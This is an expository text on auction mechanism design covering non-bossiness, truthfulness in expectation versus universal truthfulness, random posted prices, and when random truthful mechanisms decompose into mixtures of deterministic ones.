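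Non-bossiness, however, does too little to prevent collusion. The second-price auction is non-bossy, but Vickrey's warning about collusion still applies to it, since a loser can lower the winner's price by bidding less. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, argues that anyone worried about collusion should directly require that no pair of participants can gain by misreporting together. He finds the other common justifications for non-bossiness, such as fairness and simplicity, equally weak, and thinks its main use is technical, since it often makes a class of rules easier to describe.

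A stricter version of the condition also covers payments: no bidder can change what others get or pay without changing their own allocation or payment. For deterministic DSIC mechanisms, this implies the version that covers only allocations. If a bidder changes their report without changing whether they win, their payment also stays the same, so the stricter condition requires everyone else's allocation to stay the same.

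Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, prove that with one item, the only deterministic mechanisms that are truthful, individually rational and non-bossy in this stricter sense are sequential posted prices. They consider a bidder with a hidden secondary goal, such as a broker who represents two buyers. If one client cannot profitably win a second-price auction, the broker can bid zero for that client and lower the price for the other. The broker cannot do this under posted prices. Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang doubt that non-bossiness restricted to allocations has a comparable interpretation.

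Basu and Mukherjee add two fairness conditions to the allocation version of non-bossiness. Swapping two bidders' values must swap their gains, and every bidder must be able to win with some report, whatever the others report. The only truthful, non-bossy allocation rules that meet both conditions are those of second-price auctions with a common reserve price. A lookahead auction that treats the bidders alike also meets both conditions, but it is excluded because it is bossy.

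If bidders' values are independent, a seller who wants the highest expected revenue loses nothing by using a score rule, because Myerson's optimal auction is itself a score rule. If the values are correlated, a loser's report may be good evidence of what the winner would pay, but a score rule can make little use of it. With two bidders, bidder 2's report can affect bidder 1's price only when bidder 2 would get the item if bidder 1's report were too low to win, and a higher report from bidder 2 never lowers that price.

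Suppose bidder 2's value is 4 with probability 0.2 and 5 with probability 0.8, and bidder 1's value is 10 when bidder 2's is 4 and 6 when bidder 2's is 5. The lookahead auction charges bidder 1 their full value in both cases, so its expected revenue is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

No deterministic non-bossy mechanism earns more than 6. If bidder 1 wins by reporting 6 against a report of 5, then a report of 6 also wins against a report of 4, so bidder 1 never pays more than 6. If bidder 1 does not win at (6, 5), the seller can collect at most 5 from bidder 2 there. Even if the seller collects the full 10 in the other case, average revenue is at most 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.

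## Lotteries for a single bidder

Under a deterministic mechanism, a bidder who knows the rivals' reports also knows which of their own reports would win. A seller who uses chance can instead offer a lottery, such as a half chance of the item for 2. The DSIC condition allows this because x_i can be any number from 0 to 1. Truthfulness can then mean either that an honest report is best on average over the seller's random draw, or that it is best for every outcome of the draw.

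### Two standards of truthfulness

A random mechanism is truthful in expectation if reporting truthfully maximises a bidder's expected gain before the draw, whatever the rivals report. This is the DSIC condition stated earlier. A mechanism is universally truthful if the seller picks at random among deterministic DSIC mechanisms, with probabilities that do not depend on the reports. Reporting truthfully is then best even for a bidder who knows which mechanism the seller picked.

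Universal truthfulness implies truthfulness in expectation, because the truthfulness inequalities still hold after averaging over the draw. The converse fails, because two procedures can have the same winning probabilities and expected payments, yet a bidder who saw the draw before bidding might bid truthfully in one and not in the other.

### Drawing one winner

The rules (x, p) specify only each bidder's probability of winning and average payment, so the seller still has to decide who gets the item and what each bidder pays. With one item, a single random number is enough to pick at most one winner with the stated probabilities.

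With several items, there may be no lottery that gives bidders their intended chances, even if those chances allocate each item at most once on average. Dobzinski and colleagues give an example with three items and three bidders, each of whom wants a different pair. Giving each bidder a ½ chance of their pair allocates each item exactly once on average. But any two pairs share an item, so at most one bidder can get their pair in any draw. The three chances can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 3/2.

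The seller can collect payments using the rule described earlier, which charges the winner p_i/x_i and the losers nothing, so no winner pays more than their report. A bidder with x_i = 0 never wins, and their p_i is zero because individual rationality rules out a positive payment and the seller cannot pay bidders.

The earlier schedule gives a bidder no chance of winning for reports below 4, a half chance from 4 up to 10, and a sure win from 10 on. The expected payments are 0, 2 and 7 respectively. Under the p_i/x_i rule, a bidder who reports 8 wins with probability ½ and pays 2 ÷ ½ = 4 if she wins, while a bidder who reports 12 wins for certain and pays 7.

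### What truthfulness in expectation assumes

A coin toss between posted prices of 4 and 10 gives the same winning probabilities and expected payments as the procedure just described. The table compares the two, labelling that procedure "one charge" because each report leads to a single charge on winning. Heads means that a bidder with a half chance wins under "one charge", and that the posted price is 4 under the random price.

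| True value | Report | One charge, heads | One charge, tails | Random price, heads | Random price, tails | Average gain under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2½ |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

At both values, the bidder gains more on average by reporting truthfully than by lying, so both procedures are truthful in expectation. Only the random price is universally truthful, because the bidder does at least as well by reporting truthfully whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the other procedure, a bidder with value 12 who knew the coin would land heads would report 9 and pay 4 instead of 7. A bidder with value 9 who knew it would land tails would report 10 and gain 2 instead of nothing.

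Truthfulness in expectation therefore assumes that bidders learn nothing about the draw before they report, which the seller can ensure by drawing after the reports are in. It also assumes that bidders are risk neutral. *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (2019) names both conditions as limits on where such mechanisms apply.

Risk neutrality is harder to guarantee. Under the one-charge procedure, a bidder with value 9 can tell the truth for a half chance of gaining 5, or report 10 and gain 2 for certain. A cautious bidder may well take the certain 2. If, for example, satisfaction grows with the square root of the gain, average satisfaction is √5 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.12 from telling the truth and √2 ≈ 1.41 from lying. Under the random price, telling the truth does at least as well as lying whichever way the coin lands, so anyone who prefers more money to less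 will tell the truth, whatever their attitude to risk.

*Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (Dughmi and Peres, 2012) shows that a seller can also deal with bidders' caution by insuring them. The method keeps the allocation rule and the expected payments but changes what a bidder pays after winning or losing. The winner pays their reported value v minus the expected gain u(v), and a loser receives u(v). A bidder with value 9 has an expected gain of 2½, so they pay 6½ if they win and receive 2½ if they lose, gaining 2½ either way. Reporting 10 still gives a sure gain of 2. Reporting 5 gives a gain of 4½ if they win and ½ if they lose, which has the same average as reporting truthfully but is risky.

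In general, a truthful bidder gets a guaranteed payoff, and no lie gives a higher average payoff, so nobody who dislikes risk will lie. The seller does not need to know how cautious the bidders are. Dughmi and Peres conclude that robustness to caution is a poor argument for insisting on universal truthfulness, which is a strictly stronger property. The insured mechanism is not universally truthful, since a bidder with value 9 who knew the coin would land heads would report 4 and pay 4 instead of 6½. A bidder who enjoys risk would also prefer reporting 5 to telling the truth.

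To provide insurance, the seller must sometimes pay a bidder who gets nothing. Dughmi and Peres acknowledge that such payments may be unnatural in an auction. They also point out that an allocation rule chosen to maximise the sum of the bidders' values may no longer be the right one if bidders care about risk.

In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan considers truthfulness in expectation the more natural requirement for most purposes, and reserves universal truthfulness for bidders who are not risk neutral or who may learn something about the draw. But with a single bidder, the seller never has to choose between the two.

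### Every lottery is a random price

With the rivals' reports fixed, let x(v) be one bidder's probability of winning after reporting v, where x is any monotone function. The seller draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and lets the bidder win if r is at most x(v), which happens with probability x(v).

For any given r, the rule is deterministic. Since x is nondecreasing, any report higher than a winning one also wins, so there is a threshold T above which the bidder wins and below which they lose. The seller charges a winner T. Neither r nor T depends on the bidder's report, so the mechanism is a random choice among posted prices and is universally truthful.

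Ties aside, the bidder wins exactly when the random price T is at most v, so x is the distribution function of T. In the example, the price is 4 if r is at most ½ and 10 otherwise.

The expected payments also match when p(0) = 0. At price T, a bidder with value v gains v − T if T is below v and nothing otherwise. This gain is the length of the part of [0, v] that lies above T. A point z in [0, v] belongs to that part if T is at most z, which has probability x(z), so the expected gain is ∫_0^v x(z) dz. By the payment formula, this is also the bidder's expected gain under the original lottery. Since the winning probabilities are the same too, the expected payments are equal. In the example, a bidder who reports 8 buys only at the price of 4 and pays ½ × 4 = 2 on average. A bidder who reports 12 buys at either price and pays ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7 on average.

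The charge p(v)/x(v) is therefore the average of the random prices that a bidder with report v would accept. A winner who reports 12 pays 7 if charged this average, and either 4 or 10 if charged the random price itself.

Some schedules need extra care:

- If x(0) is above zero, the price is zero with probability x(0).
- If even the highest report wins with a probability below 1, the price is infinite the rest of the time.
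- At a jump, x can take any value between the levels on either side. If a report of exactly 4 wins with probability ¼, then the price is 4 for every r up to ½, but a bidder who reports 4 wins only if r is at most ¼.
- If p(0) is not zero, the bidder also pays or receives that fixed amount, whatever they report.

The converse follows directly, because if the seller draws a price without looking at the bidder's report, a higher report cannot lower the bidder's chance of winning. Goldberg and Ventre (2011), in *Using Lotteries to Approximate the Optimal Revenue*, prove the equivalence for goods that the seller can copy without limit, where each bidder can be treated separately.

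The bidder also reveals less when the seller uses a random price. To run the lottery directly, the seller needs to know the bidder's value, but a bidder who faces a posted price only accepts or declines. As Feng and Liu note, this discloses only whether the value exceeds the price.

The equivalence depends on each bidder having a single private number. Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009), in *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, study a variant of auctions for many identical units, where a bidder has a separate value for each quantity. In this setting, a fast mechanism that is truthful in expectation can get arbitrarily close to the maximum total value, but no fast universally truthful mechanism can guarantee appreciably more than half of it.

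### What a single bidder's lottery can add

If the seller knows how likely each value is, a lottery's expected revenue is the average of the expected revenues from the posted prices it mixes, weighted by their probabilities. At least one of those prices earns at least as much as the lottery, so a seller who cares only about expected revenue from one bidder gains nothing by randomising.

A seller with another goal, such as leaving the buyer some of the gains from trade, may need to mix posted prices. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) considers the trade-offs in which neither the seller's revenue nor the buyer's gain can rise without lowering the other. With one buyer, mixing two posted prices can achieve any such trade-off, whatever the distribution of values. For regular distributions, such as the uniform, a single price is enough.

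Lotteries also help a seller who knows the possible values but not their probabilities and wants to guarantee a good share of the bidder's value on average. Suppose the value is either 4 or 10. A price of 4 collects all of the low value but only 40% of the high one, and a price of 10 collects nothing from the low value. A seller who charges 4 with probability ⅝ and 10 with probability ⅜ collects 2.5 on average from a value of 4 and 6.25 from a value of 10, which is 62.5% of the value in both cases.

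No individually rational DSIC mechanism guarantees more. Every such mechanism offers a random price, possibly with a payment to the bidder, and prices other than 4 and 10 only lose revenue. Making 4 more likely lowers the share collected when the value is 10, and making it less likely lowers the share collected when the value is 4. Goldberg and Ventre prove that the same limit holds with any number of bidders when the seller has unlimited copies.

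They also treat values that can lie anywhere between 1 and some maximum H. In their lottery, a bidder with value v wins with probability (1 + ln v)/(1 + ln H), where ln is the natural logarithm. By the payment formula, the expected payment is v/(1 + ln H), which is the same fraction of the bidder's value whatever that value is. If H is 20, the fraction is about a quarter, and a bidder with value 8 wins with probability 0.77 and pays 2 on average. A fixed price can guarantee only a twentieth, because it must be at most 1 to sell to a bidder with the lowest value, and 1 is a twentieth of the highest value.

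The proof that no truthful mechanism does better treats each mechanism as a random price. Let the value be at least y with probability 1/y, for every y from 1 to H. Any posted price y from 1 to H then earns y × 1/y = 1 on average, and no other price earns more, so no random price can earn more than 1 on average. The average value is 1 + ln H. A mechanism that collected more than the fraction 1/(1 + ln H) of the value at every value would therefore earn more than 1 on average, which is impossible.

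### Several bidders at once

The construction works for each bidder separately, so a seller with several bidders can turn each one's schedule into a random price. If there are enough copies for everyone, the seller can draw these prices independently. Independent draws also work in some markets where the buyer sets the prices. In *Beyond Worst-Case Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2022), a buyer faces many sellers, and each seller's chance of making a sale rises in at most two steps. The buyer can reproduce this rule by choosing randomly between two posted prices, independently for each seller.

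If the seller draws each bidder's random price separately, she may sell the same item twice. Suppose a mechanism gives each of two bidders a half chance of winning with any report of 4 or more. Each bidder's random price is then 4 or infinite, with equal probability. If both report 8 and the seller tosses a separate coin for each, there is a one-quarter chance that both win, even though their winning probabilities add up to only 1. In this example, the seller can avoid the problem by tossing a single coin. On heads, she offers the item to bidder 1 at 4 and makes bidder 2 no offer, and on tails she does the reverse.

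Drawing one winner after the reports are in avoids a double sale, but it may not leave each bidder with a threshold price. Suppose the seller gives the item to bidder 1 if r is below x_1, and to bidder 2 if r lies in the next stretch, of length x_2. Suppose also that when bidder 2 raises their report, x_1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and x_2 rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The rise in x_2 satisfies monotonicity, but bidder 2's stretch moves from 0.5–0.8 to 0.2–0.6. If r is 0.7, bidder 2 wins with the lower report and loses with the higher one. To make the mechanism universally truthful, the seller needs a way of drawing that gives every bidder a threshold price for each outcome of the draw and never lets two bidders win at the same profile.

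## When a random mechanism is a mixture of deterministic ones

A mixture of deterministic DSIC mechanisms reproduces a DSIC mechanism if it gives every bidder the same winning probability and the same expected payment at every profile of values. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that such a mixture exists for every DSIC mechanism with two bidders, and for every one with any number of bidders if each has only two possible values. With three bidders and three possible values each, they found a DSIC mechanism that no such mixture reproduces.

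These results answer an open question from a 2004 paper by Aranyak Mehta and Vijay Vazirani on digital goods, which a seller can copy without limit. According to Dobzinski and Dughmi, that paper showed that truthfulness in expectation and universal truthfulness are equally powerful for such goods. With a single item, however, the bidders' random prices have to be coordinated.

### Two bidders

Take any DSIC mechanism for two bidders in which a bidder who reports zero pays nothing. The seller draws one number r uniformly between 0 and 1, and then:

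- bidder 1 wins if r is at most x_1;
- bidder 2 wins if 1 − r is less than x_2, which is the same as r being greater than 1 − x_2;
- otherwise the seller keeps the item.

Bidder 1 wins on the interval [0, x_1], and bidder 2 wins on [1 − x_2, 1]. A higher report never shortens a bidder's interval, and the end at 0 or 1 stays fixed.

The two bidders never both win. That would require 1 − x_2 < r ≤ x_1, which is impossible because feasibility requires x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1.

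Once r is drawn, each bidder faces a threshold price, as in the single-bidder case, because raising a report never shortens that bidder's stretch. For every r, the rule with these thresholds as prices is therefore a deterministic DSIC mechanism.

Each bidder, taken alone, faces the random price from the previous section, so the winning probabilities and expected payments are correct. This includes bidder 2, whose price comes from 1 − r, because 1 − r is also uniform between 0 and 1.

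This fixes the earlier example, in which bidder 2's stretch moved from 0.5–0.8 to 0.2–0.6 when they reported more. Their stretch now runs from 0.7 to 1 with the lower report and from 0.6 to 1 with the higher one.

As a full example, suppose each bidder's winning probability is their share of the total reported value, so x_1 = v_1/(v_1 + v_2) and x_2 = v_2/(v_1 + v_2). Bidder 1 wins if r is at most v_1/(v_1 + v_2), which rearranges to

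v_1 ≥ v_2 × r/(1 − r).

Bidder 1's price is therefore bidder 2's report multiplied by r/(1 − r), and bidder 2's price is bidder 1's report multiplied by (1 − r)/r. For r = ½, this is the second-price auction. For other values of r, it is a second-price auction that favours one of the bidders. If the reports are 6 and 2, bidder 1 should win three quarters of the time, and five possible draws give these results:

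| r | Price for bidder 1 (value 6) | Price for bidder 2 (value 2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 24.00 | bidder 1 pays 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 6.00 | bidder 1 pays 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 4.67 | 2.57 | bidder 1 pays 4.67 |
| 0.8 | 8.00 | 1.50 | bidder 2 pays 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 18.00 | 0.67 | bidder 2 pays 0.67 |

The winner changes at r = 0.75, where the prices are 6 and 2. Averaged over all r, bidder 1 pays 2(ln 4 − 0.75) ≈ 1.27. The payment formula gives the same number: 6 × ¾ − (6 − 2 ln 4), where 6 − 2 ln 4 is the area under z/(z + 2) from 0 to 6. Bidder 2 pays about 0.23 on average by either calculation.

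A single deterministic mechanism cannot reproduce this lottery, because ¾ is neither 0 nor 1. (Liu and colleagues study when one deterministic mechanism can match a random one on averages over the bidders' values.)

If there are gaps between the possible values, the allocation rule doesn't determine the payments, so the seller has to choose prices that reproduce the original mechanism's payments. Dobzinski and colleagues set each price by dividing the extra payment for an increase in probability by the size of that increase. Suppose the earlier bidder, with possible values 2, 6 and 12 and winning probabilities 0, ½ and 1, pays 0, 3 and 9. The first half chance costs 3 and the second costs 6, so the price is 3 ÷ ½ = 6 for r up to ½ and 6 ÷ ½ = 12 above it. If the payments are 0, 1 and 4, the two prices are 2 and 6. The truthfulness inequalities keep each price between the two neighbouring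 values, so bidders who should win are willing to buy and the others gain nothing by buying.

Because the mixture is universally truthful, risk aversion gives no bidder a reason to lie. *Approximately optimal auctions for correlated bidders*, the journal version of Dobzinski and colleagues' paper, therefore concludes that a revenue-maximising auction designed for two risk-neutral bidders remains truthful whatever their attitudes to risk, even if their values are correlated.

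The construction on a line does not extend to three bidders, because each bidder's stretch grows from its own end and a line has only two ends. The proportional lottery, in which bidder i wins with probability v_i divided by the total of the reports, is still a mixture for any number of bidders. The seller can run it by drawing an independent random number E_i for each bidder from the exponential distribution with mean 1, then choosing the bidder with the lowest E_i/v_i. Since E_i/v_i is exponentially distributed with rate v_i, bidder i has the lowest value with the required probability. Once the numbers are drawn, the winner is the bidder with the highest v_i/E_i, which is a deterministic score rule and therefore truthful.

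### Two possible values for each bidder

Now suppose there are n bidders, for any n, and bidder i's value is either low (ℓ_i) or high (h_i). Dobzinski and colleagues translate the problem about allocation rules into one about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines.

The graph has one point for each of the 2ⁿ profiles. A line joins two profiles if they differ in exactly one bidder's value, and it represents that bidder winning at both. A bidder can also win with the high value but lose with the low one, so each profile gets an extra point for every bidder whose value is high there, joined by a line to that profile alone.

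A matching is a set of lines in which no two share a point. Every matching describes a deterministic allocation rule. If a profile is on a chosen line, that line determines the winner, and otherwise the seller keeps the item. No profile has two winners, since it is on at most one chosen line. The rule is monotone because any line that makes a bidder win with the low value also makes them win with the high value. Conversely, every monotone deterministic rule gives a matching. With two bidders, the graph has four profiles, four lines between them and four extra lines. It has 30 matchings, equal to the number of deterministic rules counted earlier.

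A random mechanism puts weights on the lines. Suppose that, with the rivals' reports fixed, bidder i wins with probability x when reporting low and y when reporting high. The line between the two profiles gets weight x, and bidder i's extra line at the high profile gets weight y − x, which is nonnegative by monotonicity. The weights of the lines at any profile add to the probability of a sale there, which is at most 1. The mechanism is a mixture of deterministic ones if these weights are an average of matchings, where a matching gives each line a weight of 0 or 1.

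Every ring of lines in this graph has an even number of lines because the graph is bipartite, meaning that its points fall into two groups and every line joins a point in one group to a point in the other. One group contains the profiles with an even number of high values, and the other contains those with an odd number. Each extra point goes in the group opposite its profile. A ring switches groups with every line and must end in the group where it started, so it switches an even number of times.

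The proof removes fractions from the weights step by step:

1. Start with a line whose weight is strictly between 0 and 1 and follow other such lines in both directions, until they either close into a ring or cannot continue.
2. Alternately raise and lower the weights along the ring or path by the same small amount. The total at every point in the middle stays the same. Each end of a path touches only one line with a fractional weight, so its total is below 1 and there is room for a change.
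3. Continue until some weight reaches 0 or 1. Then go back to the original weights and do the same with the raised and lowered lines exchanged.
4. The original weights are an average of the two results, and each result has fewer fractional weights than before. Repeating the process eventually leaves only matchings.

Step 2 would fail on a ring with an odd number of lines, because alternating around the ring would raise two neighbouring weights at once. Dobzinski and colleagues use a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann for this part of the argument.

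The payments carry over if each line has its own price. Suppose bidder i expects to pay p when reporting low and q when reporting high. The price on the line between the two profiles is p/x, and the price on the extra line is (q − p)/(y − x). On average, bidder i then pays x × p/x = p after a low report and p + (q − p) = q after a high one.

Suppose three bidders each report high or low, and each wins with probability ½ if exactly one of their two rivals reports high, and never wins otherwise. A bidder's own report doesn't affect their chance of winning, so the rule is monotone. At the profile (high, low, low), bidder 1 has no high rival and cannot win, while bidders 2 and 3 each win with probability ½. At (high, high, low), bidders 1 and 2 each win with probability ½. If all three reports are the same, the item goes unsold.

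The lines with weight ½ form a ring through the six profiles at which the item sells. The ring has six lines, and taking every other one gives a matching. In that matching,

- bidder 1 wins if bidder 3 reports high and bidder 2 reports low;
- bidder 2 wins if bidder 1 reports high and bidder 3 reports low;
- bidder 3 wins if bidder 2 reports high and bidder 1 reports low.

This is the odd rule, under which no bidder's report affects that bidder's own chances, from the section on threshold prices. The other three lines give the same rule with "high" and "low" exchanged. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two rules reproduces the lottery.

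### Three bidders with three possible values

Dobzinski and colleagues' counterexample also gives pairs of bidders a ½ chance each around a ring, but the ring has nine profiles. The possible values are a < b < c, and aab denotes the profile in which bidders 1 and 2 report a and bidder 3 reports b. Each row of the table describes an offer that the seller makes with probability ½. The price is b if the bidder must report at least b to win, and a if any report wins.

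| Row | Bidder | Reports of the other two | Winning reports | Profiles on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | bidder 1: a, bidder 2: a | b or c | aab, aac |
| 2 | 1 | bidder 2: a, bidder 3: c | any | aac, bac |
| 3 | 3 | bidder 1: b, bidder 2: a | any | bac, baa |
| 4 | 1 | bidder 2: a, bidder 3: a | b or c | baa, caa |
| 5 | 2 | bidder 1: c, bidder 3: a | any | caa, cba |
| 6 | 1 | bidder 2: b, bidder 3: a | any | cba, aba |
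| 7 | 2 | bidder 1: a, bidder 3: a | b or c | aba, aca |
| 8 | 3 | bidder 1: a, bidder 2: c | any | aca, acb |
| 9 | 2 | bidder 1: a, bidder 3: b | any | acb, aab |

Each row shares one profile with the row before it and one with the row after it, and the last row returns to the first profile. A bidder wins with probability ½ if their report and the others' reports fit a row, and with probability 0 otherwise.

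For two profiles, the next table shows each bidder's winning probability for every report they could make while the other two bidders' reports stay fixed.

| Profile | Bidder | Reporting a | Reporting b | Reporting c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| aab | 2 | **½** | ½ | ½ |
| aab | 3 | 0 | **½** | ½ |
| cba | 1 | ½ | ½ | **½** |
| cba | 2 | ½ | **½** | ½ |
| cba | 3 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

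No probability falls from left to right, so the rule is monotone here. The bold entries, which are those for the profile itself, add up to 1 in both cases. The same is true at the other seven profiles on the ring. Six profiles off the ring (abb, acc, bab, bba, cac and cca) each fit one row, so the item sells with probability ½. At the remaining twelve profiles, it never sells. The mechanism is therefore feasible and, with the stated prices, truthful in expectation.

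Each row on its own is a coin toss between a posted price and no offer, but the tosses must be linked. Every profile on the ring fits two rows that belong to different bidders, and the item always sells there, so exactly one of the two offers must be made. Offers would therefore have to alternate between made and not made around the ring. This is impossible with nine rows because nine is odd, so the first and last rows, which meet at aab, would either both make an offer or both make none.

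The argument above doesn't cover mixtures that include deterministic mechanisms whose prices differ from those in the table. To cover them, we say that a deterministic mechanism satisfies a row if the named bidder wins at both of the row's profiles on the ring. The two profiles in each row differ only in that bidder's report. A deterministic DSIC mechanism is monotone, so a bidder who wins at the lower report also wins at the higher one.

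Suppose some mixture reproduced the lottery. In each of the nine rows, the bidder wins at the lower report with probability ½, so the mixture honours each row with probability ½ and honours 9 × ½ = 4.5 rows on average. But a deterministic mechanism has at most one winner at each profile, so no two rows it honours can share a profile. Each honoured row uses two of the nine profiles, so a deterministic mechanism can honour at most four rows. The mixture's average is therefore at most 4, which contradicts 4.5, so no such mixture exists.

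A seller can still run the lottery by drawing a winner after the reports are in, but some bidder could then gain by misreporting if they knew the draw. Suppose the seller draws r and, at each profile on the ring, gives the item to the lower-numbered of the two eligible bidders if r is below ½ and to the higher-numbered one otherwise. Consider bidder 2, whose value is c, when both rivals report a. If r is 0.7 and bidder 2 reports honestly, the item goes to bidder 3, the higher-numbered of the two eligible bidders. If bidder 2 reports b instead, the eligible bidders are 1 and 2, so bidder 2 wins, pays b and gains c − b. Any other way of drawing the winner leaves the same problem somewhere on the ring.

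The lottery is still close to a mixture of deterministic mechanisms. There are nine ways to choose four rows that share no profile, and each row appears in four of them. Each choice is a deterministic DSIC mechanism, so a seller who picks one of the nine uniformly at random honours each row with probability 4/9. The resulting mixture is the original lottery with all winning probabilities and payments reduced by a ninth.

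The argument uses only the order of the three values, as Dobzinski and colleagues point out, so the counterexample works for 1, 2 and 3 as well as for 1, 10 and 100. It also extends to values that can be any number in a range. The seller can round each report down to a, b or c and keep the item if any report is below a, and any deterministic DSIC mechanism for the whole range still satisfies at most four rows. The counterexample also holds if we add bidders who never win.

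An odd ring of this kind needs at least three bidders and three values. Neighbouring rows must belong to different bidders because they are competing claims to the same profile. With two bidders, the rows would have to alternate between them, so their number would be even. With two values, each bidder's value must change an even number of times before the ring returns to its starting profile, so the total number of steps is also even. In the counterexample, each of the three bidders goes from a to b to c and back to a, which makes nine steps in total.

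### Later examples and extensions

A mixture's revenue is the average of its deterministic members' revenues, so a mechanism that earns more than every deterministic one cannot be a mixture. Dobzinski and colleagues construct such a mechanism on their ring by adding a fourth value, though it earns only about 0.1% more than the best deterministic one.

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kyropoulou (2016), in *Limitations of deterministic auction design for correlated bidders*, give another three-bidder example, which they describe as considerably simpler. It has 22 profiles. In 15 ordinary profiles, all three values are close to 1. These form two rings of seven, plus one profile that touches both rings. In the other seven, which are rare, one bidder's value is enormous, and the other two bidders' values are the same as in one of the ordinary profiles. A seller who offered the high-value bidder a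 price near 1 in that ordinary profile would have to charge the same low price in the rare one. The seller therefore does better to sell to one of the other two bidders in the ordinary profile.

This leaves two possible buyers at each of the seven ordinary profiles that matter for revenue, namely the extra profile and three on each ring. A random mechanism can sell at all seven by giving each of the two buyers a half chance. A deterministic mechanism must choose one buyer at the extra profile. By monotonicity, that buyer must also win at two profiles on one of the rings, where their value is slightly higher and the other reports are the same. Working around the ring from there shows that at least one of its three important profiles has no possible buyer left. The deterministic mechanism therefore loses a sale whichever buyer it chooses, and its revenue is at most 13/14 of the random mechanism's.

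Pycia and Unver (2015), in *Decomposing random mechanisms*, ask the same question about voting and matching without payments, where groups often use lotteries for fairness. If a random mechanism has a desirable property, such as giving nobody a reason to lie, is it a lottery over deterministic mechanisms that also have the property? They write the properties as linear constraints and show that a condition called total unimodularity is sufficient. It requires every square block of the constraints' coefficients to have a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. The ring of nine violates this condition. Writing a 1 wherever a profile on the ring fits a row of the table, and a 0 elsewhere, gives a nine-by-nine block with a determinant of 2 or −2, depending on the order of the rows. On a ring with an even number of profiles, the determinant would be 0.

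## The corner points of the class

The class is convex, and its corner points are the members that are not mixtures of two others. Suppose that each bidder has finitely many possible values and that the seller charges the largest payments the allocation rule allows. Each increase in a bidder's winning probability then raises the bidder's payment by the size of the increase times the value at which it occurs. Mixing two allocation rules therefore also mixes their payments, so it is enough to study the allocation rules.

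With a single bidder whose value is 1, 2 or 3, a rule consists of three winning probabilities that never fall as the value rises. The corner points are posting a price of 1, 2 or 3 and never selling. For example, winning probabilities of ¼, ½ and 1 result from posting the prices 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½.

Finitely many linear inequalities define the class, and every probability lies between 0 and 1. The class therefore has finitely many corner points, and every mechanism in it is a mixture of them, just as every point of a polygon is a weighted average of its corners. Corner points help in finding the best mechanism for a linear goal, meaning one where a mixture's score is the weighted average of the scores of the mechanisms mixed. Expected revenue is linear when the seller knows how likely each profile is, and so is the expected value of the item to whoever gets it. An average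 cannot exceed the highest number averaged, so some corner point always scores at least as well as every other mechanism in the class.

No corner point is redundant in such a search, because each is the unique best choice for some linear goal, as Niemeyer and Preusser (2025) note for a related class of rules in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*. That goal need not be sensible. For example, never selling the item is a corner point, but it is uniquely best only for goals that count some sales as losses.

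### Deterministic rules and random corner points

Every deterministic rule is a corner point. Suppose a deterministic rule is a mixture of two rules. If a bidder is certain to win at some bids, they must be certain to win at those bids under both rules, because their probability of winning cannot exceed 1 under either. If a bidder is certain to lose, their probability of winning must be 0 under both. Both rules are therefore the same as the original.

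If every rule is a mixture of deterministic rules, every corner point is deterministic. The splitting theorems of Dobzinski and colleagues show that this holds for two bidders, so when each bidder has two, three or four possible values, the corner points are exactly the 30, 594 and 19,246 deterministic rules counted earlier, respectively. If some rule is not such a mixture, at least one of the corner points that make it up must be random.

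Their lottery on a ring of nine profiles is a random corner point, so such points exist with three bidders and three values each. Suppose the lottery is a mixture of two rules. Wherever it meets a constraint with equality, both rules must too, since neither can violate the constraint. Under each rule, the bidder named in a row of the nine-row table therefore has the same chance at all winning reports, and the chances in two neighbouring rows sum to 1. If the chance in row 1 is w, it is 1 − w in row 2, w in row 3 and so on, up to w in row 9. Rows 9 and 1 are also neighbours, so w + w = 1, which means that w is ½ and both rules are the same as the lottery.

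### A graph of commitments

Dobzinski and colleagues simplify the constraints by describing a rule through its rises. With the rival reports fixed, the rise at a value is the bidder's winning probability at that value minus the probability at the next value down. At the lowest value, the rise is the winning probability itself. A bidder's chance of winning is therefore the sum of the rises at or below their report. Monotonicity requires that no rise is negative, and feasibility requires that, for each profile, the rises at or below the bidders' reports sum to at most 1 across all bidders.

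In a deterministic rule, every rise is 0 or 1. A rise of 1 at t is a commitment to let the bidder win at t and at every higher report while the rivals' reports stay the same. The possible commitments are the vertices of a graph, and an edge joins two of them if they clash, meaning that both apply at some profile. Two commitments to the same bidder against the same rival reports always clash, since the bidder has only one threshold for those reports.

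For two bidders whose values can each be 1 or 2, there are eight commitments. The table lists those that apply at each profile, where "from 2 against 1" means that the bidder wins by reporting 2 or more when the rival reports 1.

| Profile | Commitments to bidder 1 | Commitments to bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | from 1 against 1 | from 1 against 1 |
| (1, 2) | from 1 against 2 | from 1 against 1, from 2 against 1 |
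| (2, 1) | from 1 against 1, from 2 against 1 | from 1 against 2 |
| (2, 2) | from 1 against 2, from 2 against 2 | from 1 against 2, from 2 against 2 |

Any two commitments in the same row clash. A deterministic rule is an edge-free set, meaning a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. For example, the second-price auction in which bidder 1 wins ties commits to bidder 1 winning from value 1 up when bidder 2's value is 1, and from value 2 up when bidder 2's value is 2. It commits to bidder 2 winning from value 2 up when bidder 1's value is 1. A random rule gives each vertex a weight equal to the rise, and the weights in each row sum to at most 1.

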